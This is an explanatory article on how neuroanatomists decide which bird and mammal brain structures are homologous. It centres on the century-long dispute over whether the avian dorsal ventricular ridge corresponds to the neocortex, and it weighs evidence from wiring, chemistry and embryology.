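# Homologous brain structures: how researchers match animal brains to human ones, and what the match says about experience

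## What it means for two brain structures to correspond

Two brain structures in different species are homologous when both descend from one structure in a common ancestor. For example, mice and humans both inherited the hippocampus, a region important for memory, from their last common ancestor. Researchers rely on such matches whenever they apply findings from animal brains to the human brain. Philosophers and biologists also use them when they ask which animals have subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that animal. Neuroanatomists largely agree on how the large divisions of the mouse brain match those of the human brain, but many matches between birds and mammals are disputed, and the debate over the bird forebrain has lasted more than a century.

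It is hard to say whether a crow's brain has anything that corresponds to the human cortex. Crows count and use tools, and in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün says a bird with a 10-gram brain performs about as well as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram brain. But crows have no neocortex, the six-layered sheet of neurons that makes up most of the human cerebral cortex. Most of a crow's forebrain consists of clusters of neurons without obvious layers.

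Harvey Karten, an American neuroanatomist who began mapping pigeon brains in the 1960s, compared the wiring of bird and mammal brains. He studied the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), a large mass of tissue that bulges into the fluid-filled cavity of the bird forebrain, and found chains of neurons much like those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these chains from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles, an anatomist at the University of Murcia in Spain, studied embryos. He found that the DVR and the neocortex grow from different patches of the embryonic forebrain, and concluded that they are different structures. Both men's observations were accurate. New data on both wiring and development came out in 2025, but specialists still disagreed. Maria Tosches of Columbia University told Quanta that Puelles was right, Güntürkün thought the results were closer to Karten's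 ideas, and Fernando García-Moreno, who led one of the new studies, thought both men were right. Their disagreement is partly about brains and partly about what "corresponds" means.

### Homology, analogy and convergence

The English anatomist Richard Owen defined "homologue" and "analogue" in 1843, sixteen years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. He defined a homologue as the "same organ in different animals under every variety of ...", and an analogue as a part that does the same job as some part of another animal. As Brigandt recounts in *Homology*, the idea of homology is older than the word. The French naturalist Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire had already noticed that a bone can change shape and use from one species to the next and still sit next to the same parts.

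Anatomists of Owen's generation explained how organs that differ in form and function could be the same organ by pointing to an ideal plan, or type, shared by all the animals in a group. Darwin replaced this plan with a common ancestor. In his account, a human arm and a whale's flipper are the same organ because both descend, with modifications, from one limb in one ancestral species. This changed the explanation of homology more than the method of finding it. Brigandt points out that Darwin's contemporaries still identified homologies as their predecessors had, by comparing positions and embryos, and only afterwards drew the family trees.

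In 1870, the British zoologist Edwin Ray Lankester complained that evolutionists were using the old word "homology" without giving it a new meaning. His paper *On the use of the term Homology in modern Zoology* defined organ A in one animal as homologous with organ B in another if both were inherited from an organ C in a common ancestor. Lankester wanted to call this relation "homogeny", but biologists kept "homology". His other term, "homoplasy", survived. It means close resemblance that two species did not inherit, which arises when similar pressures act on similar materials. Lankester gave the example of two peoples who have never met but may each invent a stone axe of the same shape because the work requires it.

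Convergence is the more familiar word for the process, in which similar features evolve separately in different lineages. Analogy is a looser term than either. Any two organs with the same function are analogous, even if they look very different and whether or not they share an ancestor.

### Corresponding as what?

The wings of bats and birds are homologous as forelimbs but convergent as wings. Both animals inherited forelimbs from their last common ancestor, which could not fly. Each lineage then evolved wings independently, and the wings differ in structure. Lancaster University's *Analogy (biology)* contrasts the feathers of a bird's wing with the skin of a bat's.

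Lankester had already argued that two structures are homologous only in what they inherit from their common ancestor. The forelimbs of mammals, reptiles and fishes are homologous only as far as the ancestor's limb went, and the further back the ancestor, the cruder that limb. Birds and mammals both have four-chambered hearts with two ventricles, but he reasoned that their common ancestor probably had three chambers and a single ventricle. The bird's two ventricles together are therefore homologous to the mammal's two together, but the bird's right ventricle is not homologous to the mammal's right ventricle. A claim of homology therefore has to state what the two structures are homologous as.

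For brains, there are at least five ways to fill in the blank:

- As a gene: the ancestor had the gene, and perhaps already used it in the same tissue.
- As a cell type: the ancestor had neurons of this type. Researchers usually look for a shared set of transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on or off and so help to fix what a cell becomes.
- As a circuit: the ancestor had neurons connected in this pattern. The pattern at issue in birds is a three-station circuit, in which one group of neurons receives input from the thalamus (the relay through which most sensory signals reach the forebrain), another integrates it, and another sends the output away.
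- As a region: the ancestor had this territory, in this place among its neighbours.
- As the bearer of a function: the ancestor's structure already did this job. If it did not, two structures that now do the same job are merely analogous.

A match at one of these levels does not guarantee a match at another. The gene pax-6 helps build both the compound eyes of insects and the camera-like eyes of vertebrates. Insects and vertebrates inherited the gene from a common ancestor, but Brigandt notes that their eyes evolved separately. The same organ can also develop differently in different species. The gut is the same organ in all vertebrates, yet it forms from the roof of the embryonic gut cavity in sharks, from the floor in lampreys, and from both in amphibians.

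*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* compared cells from chickens, mice and reptiles. It found that birds and other land vertebrates share most types of inhibitory neurons, which lower the activity of the cells they contact. Excitatory neurons, which raise that activity, have stayed similar in the hippocampal region but diverged elsewhere in the upper forebrain. Whether a chicken's forebrain has the same cells as a mouse's therefore depends on the type of cell and the region.

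### Field homology

Sometimes a region matches as a whole although its parts cannot be paired. *Field Homology in the Brain of Vertebrates* (Puelles and Garcia-Calero, 2026) illustrates this with the pretectum, a small territory next to the midbrain. Suppose that it contains three more nuclei (compact clusters of neurons) in mammals than in birds. Researchers could not then match the nuclei one to one. But in both groups the pretectum grows from the same patch of the embryonic brain, with the same neighbours and similar developmental genes at work, so everything that grows from the patch in a bird corresponds to everything that grows from it in a mammal. This is called a field homology. The same reasoning applies to Lankester's ventricles, which are matched as a pair.

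The word "field" comes from embryology. A developmental field is a patch of embryonic tissue whose cells signal to one another and together build one part of the body. If an experimenter removes the whole patch, that part is missing, but if a small piece remains, it can often rebuild the full structure. Fields subdivide as the embryo grows, so a field for the head contains a field for the brain, which contains smaller ones. Field homologies nest in the same way, and when a fine-grained match fails, Puelles and Garcia-Calero advise falling back on the next larger field that both species share.

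Some critics find field homology too vague to be useful. If fields are defined broadly enough, any two vertebrates are field-homologous from end to end. And knowing that two adult regions grew from the same patch does not tell an experimenter whether their neurons do similar things. Puelles and Garcia-Calero answer that anatomists can use a field to decide where to look. Their example is the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons that in mammals lies deep beneath a part of the cortex called the insula. Birds were thought to lack one. When Puelles and Garcia-Calero searched the matching field in birds for cells that express the same marker gene, *Nr4a2*, they found a candidate just under the brain's surface. The example shows how useful the method can be, though the identification still depends on the gene marking the same kind of cell in both groups.

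Other critics, including the biologists Georg Striedter and Glenn Northcutt, doubt that a match between embryonic patches implies any match between the adult structures, given cases like the gut.

### How anatomists recognise a homologue

Anatomists cannot dissect the common ancestor, so they infer its structures from those of its descendants. They have long used three criteria to do this, which the German zoologist Adolf Remane codified in the twentieth century.

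The oldest criterion is position, which goes back to Geoffroy. Homologous bones usually touch the same neighbouring bones, and the same nerves supply the same muscles, even when the shapes have changed greatly. In the brain, this means comparing where a structure sits relative to its neighbours. The second criterion is special detail, meaning that two structures share peculiarities their function alone would not require. The more of these they share, the less likely it is that the two lineages evolved them separately. The third is intermediate forms, a series of living or fossil species that connects two structures with very different shapes. Two of the tiny bones in the human middle ear look nothing like a lizard's jaw joint, but fossils show the old jaw bones shrinking and moving into the ear.

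The only fossil traces of brains are casts of the inside of the skull, which record only the outer shape, so neuroanatomists rely more on living species and embryos. The Estonian embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer first clearly stated the embryological criterion in 1828. It involves tracing two adult organs back through development until it is clear whether they have the same starting point.

These criteria can conflict. In the late nineteenth century, anatomists who compared adult skeletons argued that the paired fins of fishes had evolved from gill arches, while those who compared embryos argued that they had evolved from folds of skin along the body. The conflict was never settled, and according to Brigandt it helped drive young researchers out of the field. The argument over the bird DVR similarly sets evidence from adult wiring against evidence from embryos.

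For this reason Faunes, Botelho and colleagues (2015), in *On the hodological criterion for homology*, reject the search for a single master criterion. They hold that researchers should judge a homology at the level and stage of life at which they define the structure, which for large adult brain structures means comparing connections. ("Hodological" means "relating to pathways.") Brigandt instead holds that the test at every level is how a feature is distributed over a family tree of many species.

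### The family tree and the forebrain

Mammals, reptiles and birds make up the amniotes. Their last common ancestor lived about 320 million years ago, and its descendants split into one line that led to mammals and another, the sauropsids, that led to all living reptiles and birds. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* (Jiménez, Moreno-Cerdá and colleagues, 2026) summarises the genetic evidence on the order in which sauropsids branched. Lizards and snakes separated first. Turtles later parted from the line that produced crocodiles and birds, so turtles are more closely related to crows than to lizards.

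Mammals did not descend from any of the living reptile groups. In *Avian brains and a new understanding of vertebrate brain evolution*, written for an international consortium that renamed the parts of the bird brain, Jarvis, Güntürkün and Bruce (2005) warn against treating a reptile's forebrain as an earlier stage of the mammalian one. Both have been evolving for the same 320 million years.

In all of these animals the cerebrum has a lower part, the subpallium, and an upper part, the pallium. The subpallium contains the basal ganglia, which help to select and learn movements. It also produces most of the inhibitory neurons that migrate up into the pallium during development and make up its inhibitory population. Its main divisions match well between birds and mammals, and few researchers now dispute that they are homologous. The disagreement is mainly about the pallium, which makes up about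 three quarters of the cerebrum in birds.

In mammals the pallium includes the neocortex, the hippocampus, the olfactory cortex, the claustrum and part of the amygdala, a group of nuclei involved in emotion and social behaviour. The neocortex has six layers, numbered from the surface inwards. Layer 1 holds few cell bodies. Neurons in layers 2 and 3 connect mainly with other parts of the cortex. Layer 4 receives most of the input from the thalamus. Layer 5 sends axons to the brainstem and spinal cord, and layer 6 sends them mainly back to the thalamus. Signals tend to enter at layer 4, pass through layers 2 and 3, and leave from layer 5. This path is the mammalian version of the three-station circuit. Reptiles have a much simpler dorsal cortex, with three layers of which only one is dense with neurons, and a DVR beside it.

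Birds also have a DVR, which is far larger, and they have a hyperpallium above it, a ridge along the top of the brain that older books call the Wulst. The hyperpallium grows from the same embryonic region as the neocortex, and *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* describes the match between them as almost beyond doubt. The match between the hippocampal formations of birds and mammals is similarly uncontroversial. So a crow has a region that corresponds to the neocortex, but in most birds that region is small, and the DVR does much of what the neocortex does in mammals.

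In both birds and mammals, signals from the eye reach the pallium by two routes. One goes through the thalamus to the hyperpallium in birds or the primary visual cortex in mammals. The other passes through the midbrain before the thalamus, and ends in the entopallium in birds, which is part of the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), or in visual areas outside the primary visual cortex in mammals.

The table lists the main parts of the bird pallium. The third column gives the comparison that Karten and others drew from wiring, as Jarvis and colleagues present it. The last column gives the comparison by embryonic region, based on the four-part scheme of the pallium that Jiménez and colleagues describe along with competing schemes. The mesopallium, nidopallium and arcopallium together form the DVR.

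| Bird structure | Main connections | Mammalian match by wiring | Mammalian match by embryonic region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpallium | Receives sight and touch from the thalamus; sends output to the brainstem and spinal cord | Primary visual and touch areas of the neocortex | Neocortex |
| Mesopallium | Exchanges signals with the nidopallium | No agreed layer | Claustrum and insular region |
| Nidopallium | Receives sensory signals from its own input zones; passes them on within the pallium | Layers 2 and 3 | Part of the amygdala |
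| Entopallium (in the nidopallium) | Receives sight from the thalamus, by way of the midbrain | Layer 4 of visual areas outside the primary cortex | Part of the amygdala |
| Field L2 (in the nidopallium) | Receives sound from the thalamus | Layer 4 of the auditory cortex | Part of the amygdala |
| Nidopallium caudolaterale, or NCL (at the back of the nidopallium) | Receives input from several senses; sends output to the arcopallium | Prefrontal cortex, as an analogue | Part of the amygdala |
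| Arcopallium | Sends output to the brainstem and upper spinal cord | Layers 5 and 6 | Part of the amygdala |

Some of these rows are simplified. Connections often run both ways. In pigeons, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, traced fibres in both directions between the entopallium and the visual part of the mesopallium, though most ran towards the mesopallium. Some parts of the arcopallium send fibres to sensory and motor areas, unlike the mammalian amygdala, but the neighbouring posterior amygdala, which some anatomists count as part of the arcopallium, closely resembles the mammalian amygdala. The NCL is the clearest case of a match in function alone. Kersten, Moll and colleagues (2024), in *Input and Output Connections of the Crow Nidopallium Caudolaterale*, call it an analogue of the prefrontal cortex, the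 region behind the human forehead that supports planning and decisions, because it plays a similar role in crows.

### Four answers for the dorsal ventricular ridge

Karten argues that birds and mammals inherited the same circuit from a common ancestor, whose input, intermediate and output neurons were grouped in clusters. In his view, birds kept the clusters while mammals rearranged the neurons into layers, so parts of the DVR are homologous to particular layers of the neocortex.

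Striedter and Puelles argue that the DVR corresponds to the claustrum and part of the amygdala, because these mammalian structures grow from the same embryonic regions as the DVR. In their view, only the hyperpallium corresponds to the neocortex, and any similarity in wiring between the DVR and the neocortex evolved separately.

Erich Jarvis, a neurobiologist who studies vocal learning in songbirds, treats the DVR and the hyperpallium as continuous. *Global view of the functional molecular organization of the avian cerebrum* proposes that the same cell populations wrap around the ventricle, so the tissue above it partly mirrors the tissue below. It sorts the bird pallium into four populations, one for input, two for processing and one for output, and compares them with cell populations in the mammalian cortex and parts of the amygdala.

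The remaining answer is that the circuit itself is convergent, meaning that birds and mammals evolved the same kind of circuit independently from a pallium they both inherited. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared chicks, geckos and mice in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*. They found equivalent sensory circuits whose neurons arise at different times and in different regions of the embryonic brain, depending on the species.

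## Evidence from tissue stains and wiring

For much of the twentieth century, textbooks described the bird forebrain as a very large set of basal ganglia with hardly any cortex. Anatomists had based this description on how stained brain tissue looked under a microscope. From the 1960s on, new methods let them see which chemicals neurons use and where their fibres go, and the findings discredited the old description. Karten's case for the DVR relies on the same methods.

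### How the bird forebrain got the wrong names

The German anatomist Ludwig Edinger worked out the older view between 1885 and 1908. He and his students sliced the brains of fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and stained either the cell bodies or the fibres. In mammals they found a layered outer sheet over a core of clustered cells. In birds they found mostly clusters, and most of these lay below the ventricle, where the basal ganglia lie in mammals.

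Edinger also believed that evolution progressed upward from fish to humans. According to Jarvis and colleagues, he proposed that each new group of vertebrates added a part to the forebrain above the older ones. He thought the oldest part controlled instinct and the pallium controlled learning and intelligence. In his theory, mammals had enlarged the pallium, while birds had enlarged the basal ganglia. This seemed to fit the behaviour of birds, which many zoologists thought acted almost entirely on instinct.

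Edinger's successors chose names for the bird's clusters that fit the theory: paleostriatum (old striatum), archistriatum (archaic striatum), neostriatum (new striatum) and hyperstriatum (overgrown striatum). The striatum is the main input part of the basal ganglia. A 1936 textbook by Ariëns Kappers, Huber and Crosby made the names standard. Karten and his colleague William Hodos already doubted them when they published an atlas of the pigeon brain in 1967. *Revised Nomenclature for Avian Telencephalon and Some Related Brainstem Nuclei*, by Reiner, Perkel and colleagues, reports that Karten and Hodos kept the names because everyone else used them.

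### Matching by chemistry

The mammalian striatum has a distinctive chemistry, which anatomists could look for in birds. One method is to soak a slice of brain in a solution that a particular enzyme in the tissue turns into a coloured deposit. Another is to apply antibodies that stick to one protein and carry a coloured or fluorescent tag.

In mammals the striatum is rich in acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that breaks down the transmitter acetylcholine. In birds only the paleostriatum augmentatum and a neighbouring lobe, both near the base of the forebrain, stained strongly for it. Dopamine fibres from the midbrain also end densely in this small region, as they do in the mammalian striatum. Later work found the striatum's two characteristic types of output neuron there too. One type contains the signalling molecule substance P and seems to promote planned movements, and the other contains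 enkephalin and seems to hold back unwanted ones. Birds therefore have a striatum of about the same relative size as a mammal's, and the large region above it is not part of the striatum.

Researchers can misidentify a group of neurons if they rely on a single stain. Neurons that release dopamine and neurons that release noradrenaline both contain the enzyme tyrosine hydroxylase, but only the noradrenaline neurons also contain the enzyme that converts dopamine into noradrenaline. The pigeon atlas labeled one group of brainstem cells the locus coeruleus, which in mammals is a noradrenaline group. When Reiner and colleagues compared slices stained for each enzyme, they found that the front part of the group contained tyrosine hydroxylase but not the second enzyme. That part was therefore a dopamine group, and it has a counterpart in mammals under another name.

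### Matching by connections

Stains could rule out most of the bird forebrain as striatum, but they could not easily establish what it was. For that, anatomists needed to know where its signals came from and where they went. Tract tracing answers this by using the neurons' own transport system, which carries material along axons in both directions. A typical experiment goes like this:

1. The anatomist finds the region with the help of a brain atlas and injects a tiny amount of tracer through a fine glass pipette.
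2. Neurons take up the tracer and carry it along their axons. A forward (anterograde) tracer travels from cell bodies to axon tips and marks the places to which the region sends signals. A backward (retrograde) tracer travels from axon tips to cell bodies and marks the places from which the region receives them.
3. After some hours or days, the anatomist removes and slices the brain and makes the tracer visible with fluorescent light or a chemical reaction.
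4. The anatomist maps the labelled cells and fibres. Kersten and colleagues, for example, plotted a dot for every backward-labelled cell in slices through a whole crow brain.
5. A second injection at the other end checks the result. If region A sends fibres to region B, a backward tracer in B should label cell bodies in A.

The main risks are that the tracer spreads into neighbouring tissue and that damaged fibres passing through the injection site take it up. Both produce false connections in the results.

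Tracing axons could correct matches that looked sound on position alone. The 1967 atlas labelled one cluster of brainstem neurons as the hypoglossal nucleus, which drives the tongue in mammals. Later studies found that the cluster's axons ran to muscles of the upper neck. The neurons that drive a bird's tongue and syrinx, its vocal organ, were in a nearby cluster with a different name.

From the mid-1960s on, tracing studies of the bird forebrain showed that the so-called neostriatum and hyperstriatum receive sight, sound and touch signals from the thalamus, as the neocortex does. The archistriatum and the top of the hyperstriatum send long fibres to the brainstem and spinal cord, as the output neurons of the cortex do. Studies of gene activity in the embryo also placed these regions in the pallium.

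### The new names

In July 2002, after several years of discussion, specialists met at Duke University to agree on new names for parts of the bird brain. Reiner and colleagues published the names in 2004.

| Old name | What the old name implied | New name |
|---|---|---|
| Paleostriatum primitivum | Globus pallidus, the output part of the basal ganglia | Globus pallidus |
| Paleostriatum augmentatum | A newer part of the oldest basal ganglia | Lateral striatum |
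| Neostriatum | The human caudate and putamen, which make up the striatum | Nidopallium ("nest pallium") |
| Ectostriatum | Part of the striatum | Entopallium |
| Hyperstriatum, lower part | Extra striatum found only in birds | Mesopallium ("middle pallium") |
| Hyperstriatum, upper part | Extra striatum found only in birds | Hyperpallium ("enlarged pallium") |
| Archistriatum | The amygdala | Arcopallium ("arched pallium") for most of it; the rest joined the amygdala |

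The forum split the old hyperstriatum in two partly because of chemical differences. The upper part has many fibres containing substance P, and the lower part has many receptors for dopamine and for the signalling molecule neurotensin. The forum also chose several names that kept the abbreviations used in older papers, so N now stands for nidopallium instead of neostriatum.

The members agreed on much less than the names might suggest. They concluded that the upper three quarters of the bird cerebrum is "homologous as a field" to the mammalian region that includes the neocortex, the claustrum and part of the amygdala, but they judged the evidence too weak to match individual parts within it. The consortium that explained the reform in 2005 included both Karten and Striedter, who gave opposite answers about the DVR, and Jarvis and colleagues designed the names to be compatible with either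 answer.

Even the striatum of birds matched that of mammals only as a whole. In mammals, neurons that send fibres to the substantia nigra in the midbrain mingle with neurons that send them to the globus pallidus. In birds, the medial striatum contains mostly the first kind and the lateral striatum mostly the second. The forum therefore did not equate the two parts with the caudate and the putamen.

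The names have also changed. *Morphology, biochemistry and connectivity of Cluster N and the hippocampal formation* notes that researchers later found gene activity in part of the hyperpallium so similar to that in part of the mesopallium that they proposed redrawing the border.

### Karten's equivalent cells

Karten went further than the forum and traced the visual route through the midbrain station by station. In a pigeon, it runs from the retina to the optic tectum in the midbrain, then to the nucleus rotundus in the thalamus, and then to the entopallium. From there, signals pass to the surrounding nidopallium and then to the arcopallium, which sends them out of the pallium. In a mammal, the corresponding route runs from the retina to the superior colliculus (the mammalian tectum), then to the pulvinar in the thalamus, and then to layer 4 of visual areas outside the primary visual cortex.

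Karten matched the stations to cortical layers by their order in the chain, from input (the entopallium with layer 4) to output (the arcopallium with layers 5 and 6). The same order held for hearing and for touch on the face and beak, whose signals arrive in a region called the basorostralis. Karten thought it unlikely that two lineages had independently evolved the same chain for several senses, so he inferred that their common ancestor had it. Under his "equivalent cell hypothesis", birds and mammals share these cells, and their arrangement in clusters or layers is secondary.

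Some chemical evidence supports him. The input areas of the bird pallium and layer 4 of the neocortex share the activity of certain genes, including one for a potassium channel. The gene *ER81* is active in output neurons of the arcopallium and in layer 5. But Jarvis and colleagues report that *ER81* is not active in the output neurons of the hyperpallium, which almost everyone accepts as the counterpart of the neocortex. A marker that is missing there but present in the disputed DVR cannot by itself show that a region shares its ancestry with the neocortex.

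Karten's chain linked large regions of the bird brain, whereas the matching stations in the neocortex are stacked within a few millimetres of tissue. A patch of layer 4 sends its signals mainly to cells directly above and below it, and together these cells form a column that tends to respond to the same feature, such as one pitch of sound. If birds lacked such columns, critics could say that the two circuits were alike only in rough outline.

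### Columns in the auditory region

Wang, Brzozowska-Prechtl and Karten (2010), in *Laminar and columnar auditory cortex in avian brain*, looked for columns in chicks less than five days old. They studied the three bands of field L (L1, L2a and L3) and the adjoining part of the mesopallium. They cut slices 300 micrometres thick, kept them alive in a dish, and injected a tracer that travels in both directions into one band at a time. The injection sites were usually 80 to 200 micrometres across.

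Whichever band received the injection, the tracer formed a column that crossed all the bands at right angles. The column's dense centre was 300 to 500 micrometres wide, and nearly all the labelled neurons lay in or right beside it. L2a, the input band, sent fibres up to L1 and the mesopallium, and the mesopallium sent fibres back down through L2a to L3. In the mammalian auditory cortex, signals likewise go from layer 4 to the upper layers and then down to the deeper ones.

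They also filled single neurons with dye and found long branches running along the column. Most labelled cells in L2a were tiny, with three or four very fine, short dendrites. The researchers considered them identical in appearance to the small cells that the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal had drawn in layer 4 a century earlier.

Other features did not match. The long pyramidal neurons typical of the neocortex, whose main dendrite crosses several layers, were missing. The column also lacked an equivalent of the output layers, because the output neurons were some distance away in the arcopallium. Neither the arcopallium nor the part of the nidopallium that feeds it had columns. The slices were also too thin to show whether each column is a narrow cylinder or a section through a longer slab. Earlier recordings by Henning Scheich and colleagues suggested slabs, because birds' neurons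 tuned to one pitch lie in sheets that cut across the bands.

Wild and Krützfeldt (2010), in *Neocortical-Like Organization of Avian Auditory ‘Cortex’*, called this the first detailed anatomical evidence on a proposal Karten made over 40 years earlier. They added that no bird or reptile has a six-layered structure anywhere in its pallium. The bands of the bird auditory region are layers of a kind, but much wider than cortical layers.

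### Columns in other senses

In 2020, Martin Stacho, Onur Güntürkün and colleagues published a wider survey of pigeons and barn owls. They used polarized-light imaging, which shines light that vibrates in one direction through a thin slice of brain. The fatty sheath around many axons alters this light depending on which way the axon runs, so a computer can work out the direction of the fibres at each point. The team then traced connections within small pieces of tissue.

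*Avian pallial circuits and cognition* (Güntürkün, von Eugen and colleagues, 2021) summarises the results. Throughout the sensory pallium, one set of fibres runs across the bands and another runs along them, crossing the first at right angles, as in the neocortex. The first set links cells into repeated columns. The second connects the columns with each other and with distant regions that serve memory, planning and movement. The pattern was much the same for sight, hearing and touch, and in both the hyperpallium and the DVR.

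The columns stop at the edge of the sensory areas, and the NCL, the arcopallium and other regions for association and movement are clusters without them. Even within the sensory areas, the circuit differs from the cortical one. Cortical layer 4 receives fairly little input from the rest of its column, whereas the bird's input areas receive heavy feedback from all the other bands. The input neurons of the DVR also send fibres directly to the striatum, which layer 4 neurons do not normally do, and the DVR reaches the thalamus only through the arcopallium.

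The similarity between the hyperpallium and the DVR complicates both sides' arguments. It makes Karten's chain look like a general feature of the bird's sensory pallium, as he supposed. But if one brain has the same circuit in two regions, an anatomist cannot use the circuit to determine which region corresponds to the neocortex. Jarvis's view avoids this problem because it treats the two regions as continuous. Puelles and Striedter have to say that one of the bird's circuits has a counterpart by descent in the neocortex and that a very similar circuit beside it does not.

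In 2026, Lu and colleagues added detail on the visual part of this circuit, in which the connections from the entopallium to the mesopallium far outnumber those running back. They injected pigeons with a modified herpes virus that moves forward along axons and crosses into the next neuron. Because such a virus reaches indirect targets if left too long, they tested waiting times from 36 to 76 hours and settled on 56. When they injected the virus and a tracer that moves backward along axons into the same spot in the entopallium, some mesopallial neurons picked up both, so single neurons there can receive signals from the entopallium and send signals back.

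The sparse return path fits poorly with the heavy feedback that Güntürkün and colleagues describe. Both findings could be right if most of the feedback comes from the nidopallium, which Lu and colleagues did not inject. They used three pigeons for each injection site, so differences between individual birds could also have affected their results.

### The whole forebrain as a network

Researchers can also compare wiring on a larger scale. Murray Shanahan, Güntürkün and colleagues combined published tracing results for the pigeon cerebrum into a connectome, a map in which each region is a point and each known pathway is a line. Mathematical analysis of the map can then identify which regions form clusters and which ones connect the clusters.

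According to Güntürkün and colleagues, the pigeon brain's wiring is a "small-world" network, in which regions form tight clusters but any region can reach any other in a few steps. The clusters handle sensation, association, emotion and memory, and preparation for movement. A small core of hubs, regions with unusually many connections, links the clusters. The hubs are prefrontal, premotor and parahippocampal (next to the hippocampus). Mammals have the same kinds of hubs, and these hubs matter for some theories of consciousness.

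Even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, has hubs. In birds and mammals, the same kinds of regions serve as hubs, but this comparison depends on how the regions are labeled. The pigeon's "prefrontal" hub is the NCL, which is an analogue of the prefrontal cortex, not a homologue. Güntürkün and colleagues conclude that birds and mammals cannot have inherited the whole network. They suggest that both inherited an older core network and that each lineage then added new regions in similar positions.

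### Do shared connections mean shared ancestry?

Karten's inference assumes that connections change slowly and that complex patterns rarely evolve twice, but neither assumption is safe. The striatum is the same structure in birds and mammals, yet its two output paths are sorted differently in the two groups. Even among birds, published descriptions of the auditory region's wiring differ. In zebra finches, nearly all of its subdivisions exchange fibres, whereas in pigeons anatomists found only two of these pathways. Wang and colleagues note that different techniques may explain some of this difference.

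Similar connections can also evolve independently. Parrots and songbirds both learn their calls, and both have a cluster of neurons specialized for this in the medial striatum. Reiner and colleagues describe the two clusters as comparable but probably of independent origin. Two groups of fish, one in South America and one in Africa, evolved electric sensing separately, and Güntürkün and colleagues report that they have similar circuits for it.

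Bosman and Aboitiz (2015), in *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits*, suggest why the pallium might repeatedly evolve towards the same circuit. A brief sensory signal has to excite enough neurons to register, and inhibitory neurons then have to damp the excitation before it runs out of control. The interaction between excitation and inhibition produces rhythms that help groups of neurons coordinate. A circuit that does this well, with separate places for input, exchange and output, would be useful to any large-brained animal. Even the simple dorsal cortex of a turtle responds to a pulse of input with quick excitation and then long inhibition, much as a cat's visual cortex does. Bosman and Aboitiz leave open whether birds and mammals inherited the circuit or evolved it separately.

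This explains the general plan better than the details, because the need for balanced excitation doesn't require the input neurons to be tiny cells with three or four thin dendrites. Remane's criterion of special detail is based on such peculiarities, and they are the best part of Karten's case. But the case needs many of them, and the missing pyramidal cells and distant output neurons count against it.

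Matching regions by their connections can also be circular. To match the entopallium with layer 4 by its input, an anatomist must already know that the nucleus rotundus matches the pulvinar. The retina and the midbrain tectum are secure starting points, since few researchers doubt that birds and mammals inherited both. The thalamus is less secure. Faunes and colleagues, who favour matching by connections, acknowledge that anatomists matched parts of the thalamus "by extension" from the circuit as a whole. If the match in the thalamus rests partly on its targets in the pallium, it is not independent evidence for matching those targets. The auditory route has less of this problem, because anatomists can identify its thalamic station by the input it receives from the midbrain.

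Even the wiring evidence does not clearly favor the neocortex. In 1995, Laura Bruce and Timothy Neary proposed that the DVR corresponds to part of the amygdala, based mainly on connections in reptile brains. Wang and colleagues reply that the amygdala receives sound signals from a different part of the thalamus than field L does. Neurons in the part that supplies the amygdala respond to broad ranges of pitch and often to other senses. Field L, like the primary auditory cortex, receives its signals from a part with sharply tuned neurons arranged by pitch. Wang and colleagues add that the amygdala has no columns. This is a good argument against matching field L to the amygdala as a circuit, but it does not answer the embryonic objection, which concerns where the cells come from.

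Faunes and colleagues argue that researchers should decide what the adult DVR is by studying its circuits rather than its embryonic development. The neocortex and the amygdala, they say, are large structures in an adult brain, defined by their relations with the sense organs, the muscles and the rest of the brain. Genes can change without changing those relations, and neurons with the same connections can arise from different embryonic cells. The similarity in wiring, they observe, remains whatever genes researchers find.

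The similarity remains, but Faunes and colleagues defend the homology by using a wider definition of the term. They argue that whether the common ancestor had a trait affects how to explain a homology but not whether it is one, so traits that evolved in parallel can count as homologous. This lets them call the DVR and the neocortex homologous without claiming a common origin. Under the definition used since Lankester, homology requires a common origin, and two circuits can have all the same connections and still be convergent. Bosman and Aboitiz make a related reply to the chemical evidence. They argue that birds and mammals may share types of input and output neurons without the nidopallium as a region being homologous to the neocortex.

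Evidence from more distant relatives could help separate the two possibilities. Lampreys, jawless fish whose line split from that of other vertebrates long before the first amniotes, have a three-layered patch of pallium with input and output neurons. Güntürkün and colleagues take this as a sign that a basic pallial circuit is very old, and that birds and mammals each reworked it. Amphibians would be a closer comparison, because their brains probably look more like that of the common ancestor, but in 2015 Bosman and Aboitiz found little evidence on how amphibian circuits are organised.

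## Evidence from the embryo

Critics of Karten's proposal object that the neurons of the DVR and those of the neocortex originate in different parts of the embryo. They accept that the adult circuits are alike, but because of how a brain forms, they consider a neuron's origin better evidence of homology than its wiring.

Every vertebrate brain begins as a tube of dividing cells around a fluid-filled space, which later becomes the ventricles. In the pallium the dividing cells are radial glia, and each has a long fibre that reaches from the inner surface of the tube's wall to the outer one. When a radial glial cell divides, one of its daughter cells can become a neuron, which usually climbs the fibre. An excitatory neuron tends to settle straight outward from the spot where it formed, so anatomists can trace an adult region back to a patch of the wall. They can't use inhibitory neurons for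 this because those migrate sideways into the pallium from the subpallium.

The patches appear before the adult circuits do. Medina, Abellán and Desfilis (2019), in *Evolution of Pallial Areas and Networks Involved in Sociality*, note that at this stage the same brain divisions have similar combinations of active regulatory genes in different vertebrates. Gene activity differs more between species later, as the adult structures form. If an axon grows to a new target, the adult circuit changes but the map of patches does not. García-Moreno and Molnár (2020), in *Variations of telencephalic development that paved the way for neocortical evolution*, accordingly treat a cell's path from its origin to its final place as basic evidence for homology.

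### Four regions marked by genes

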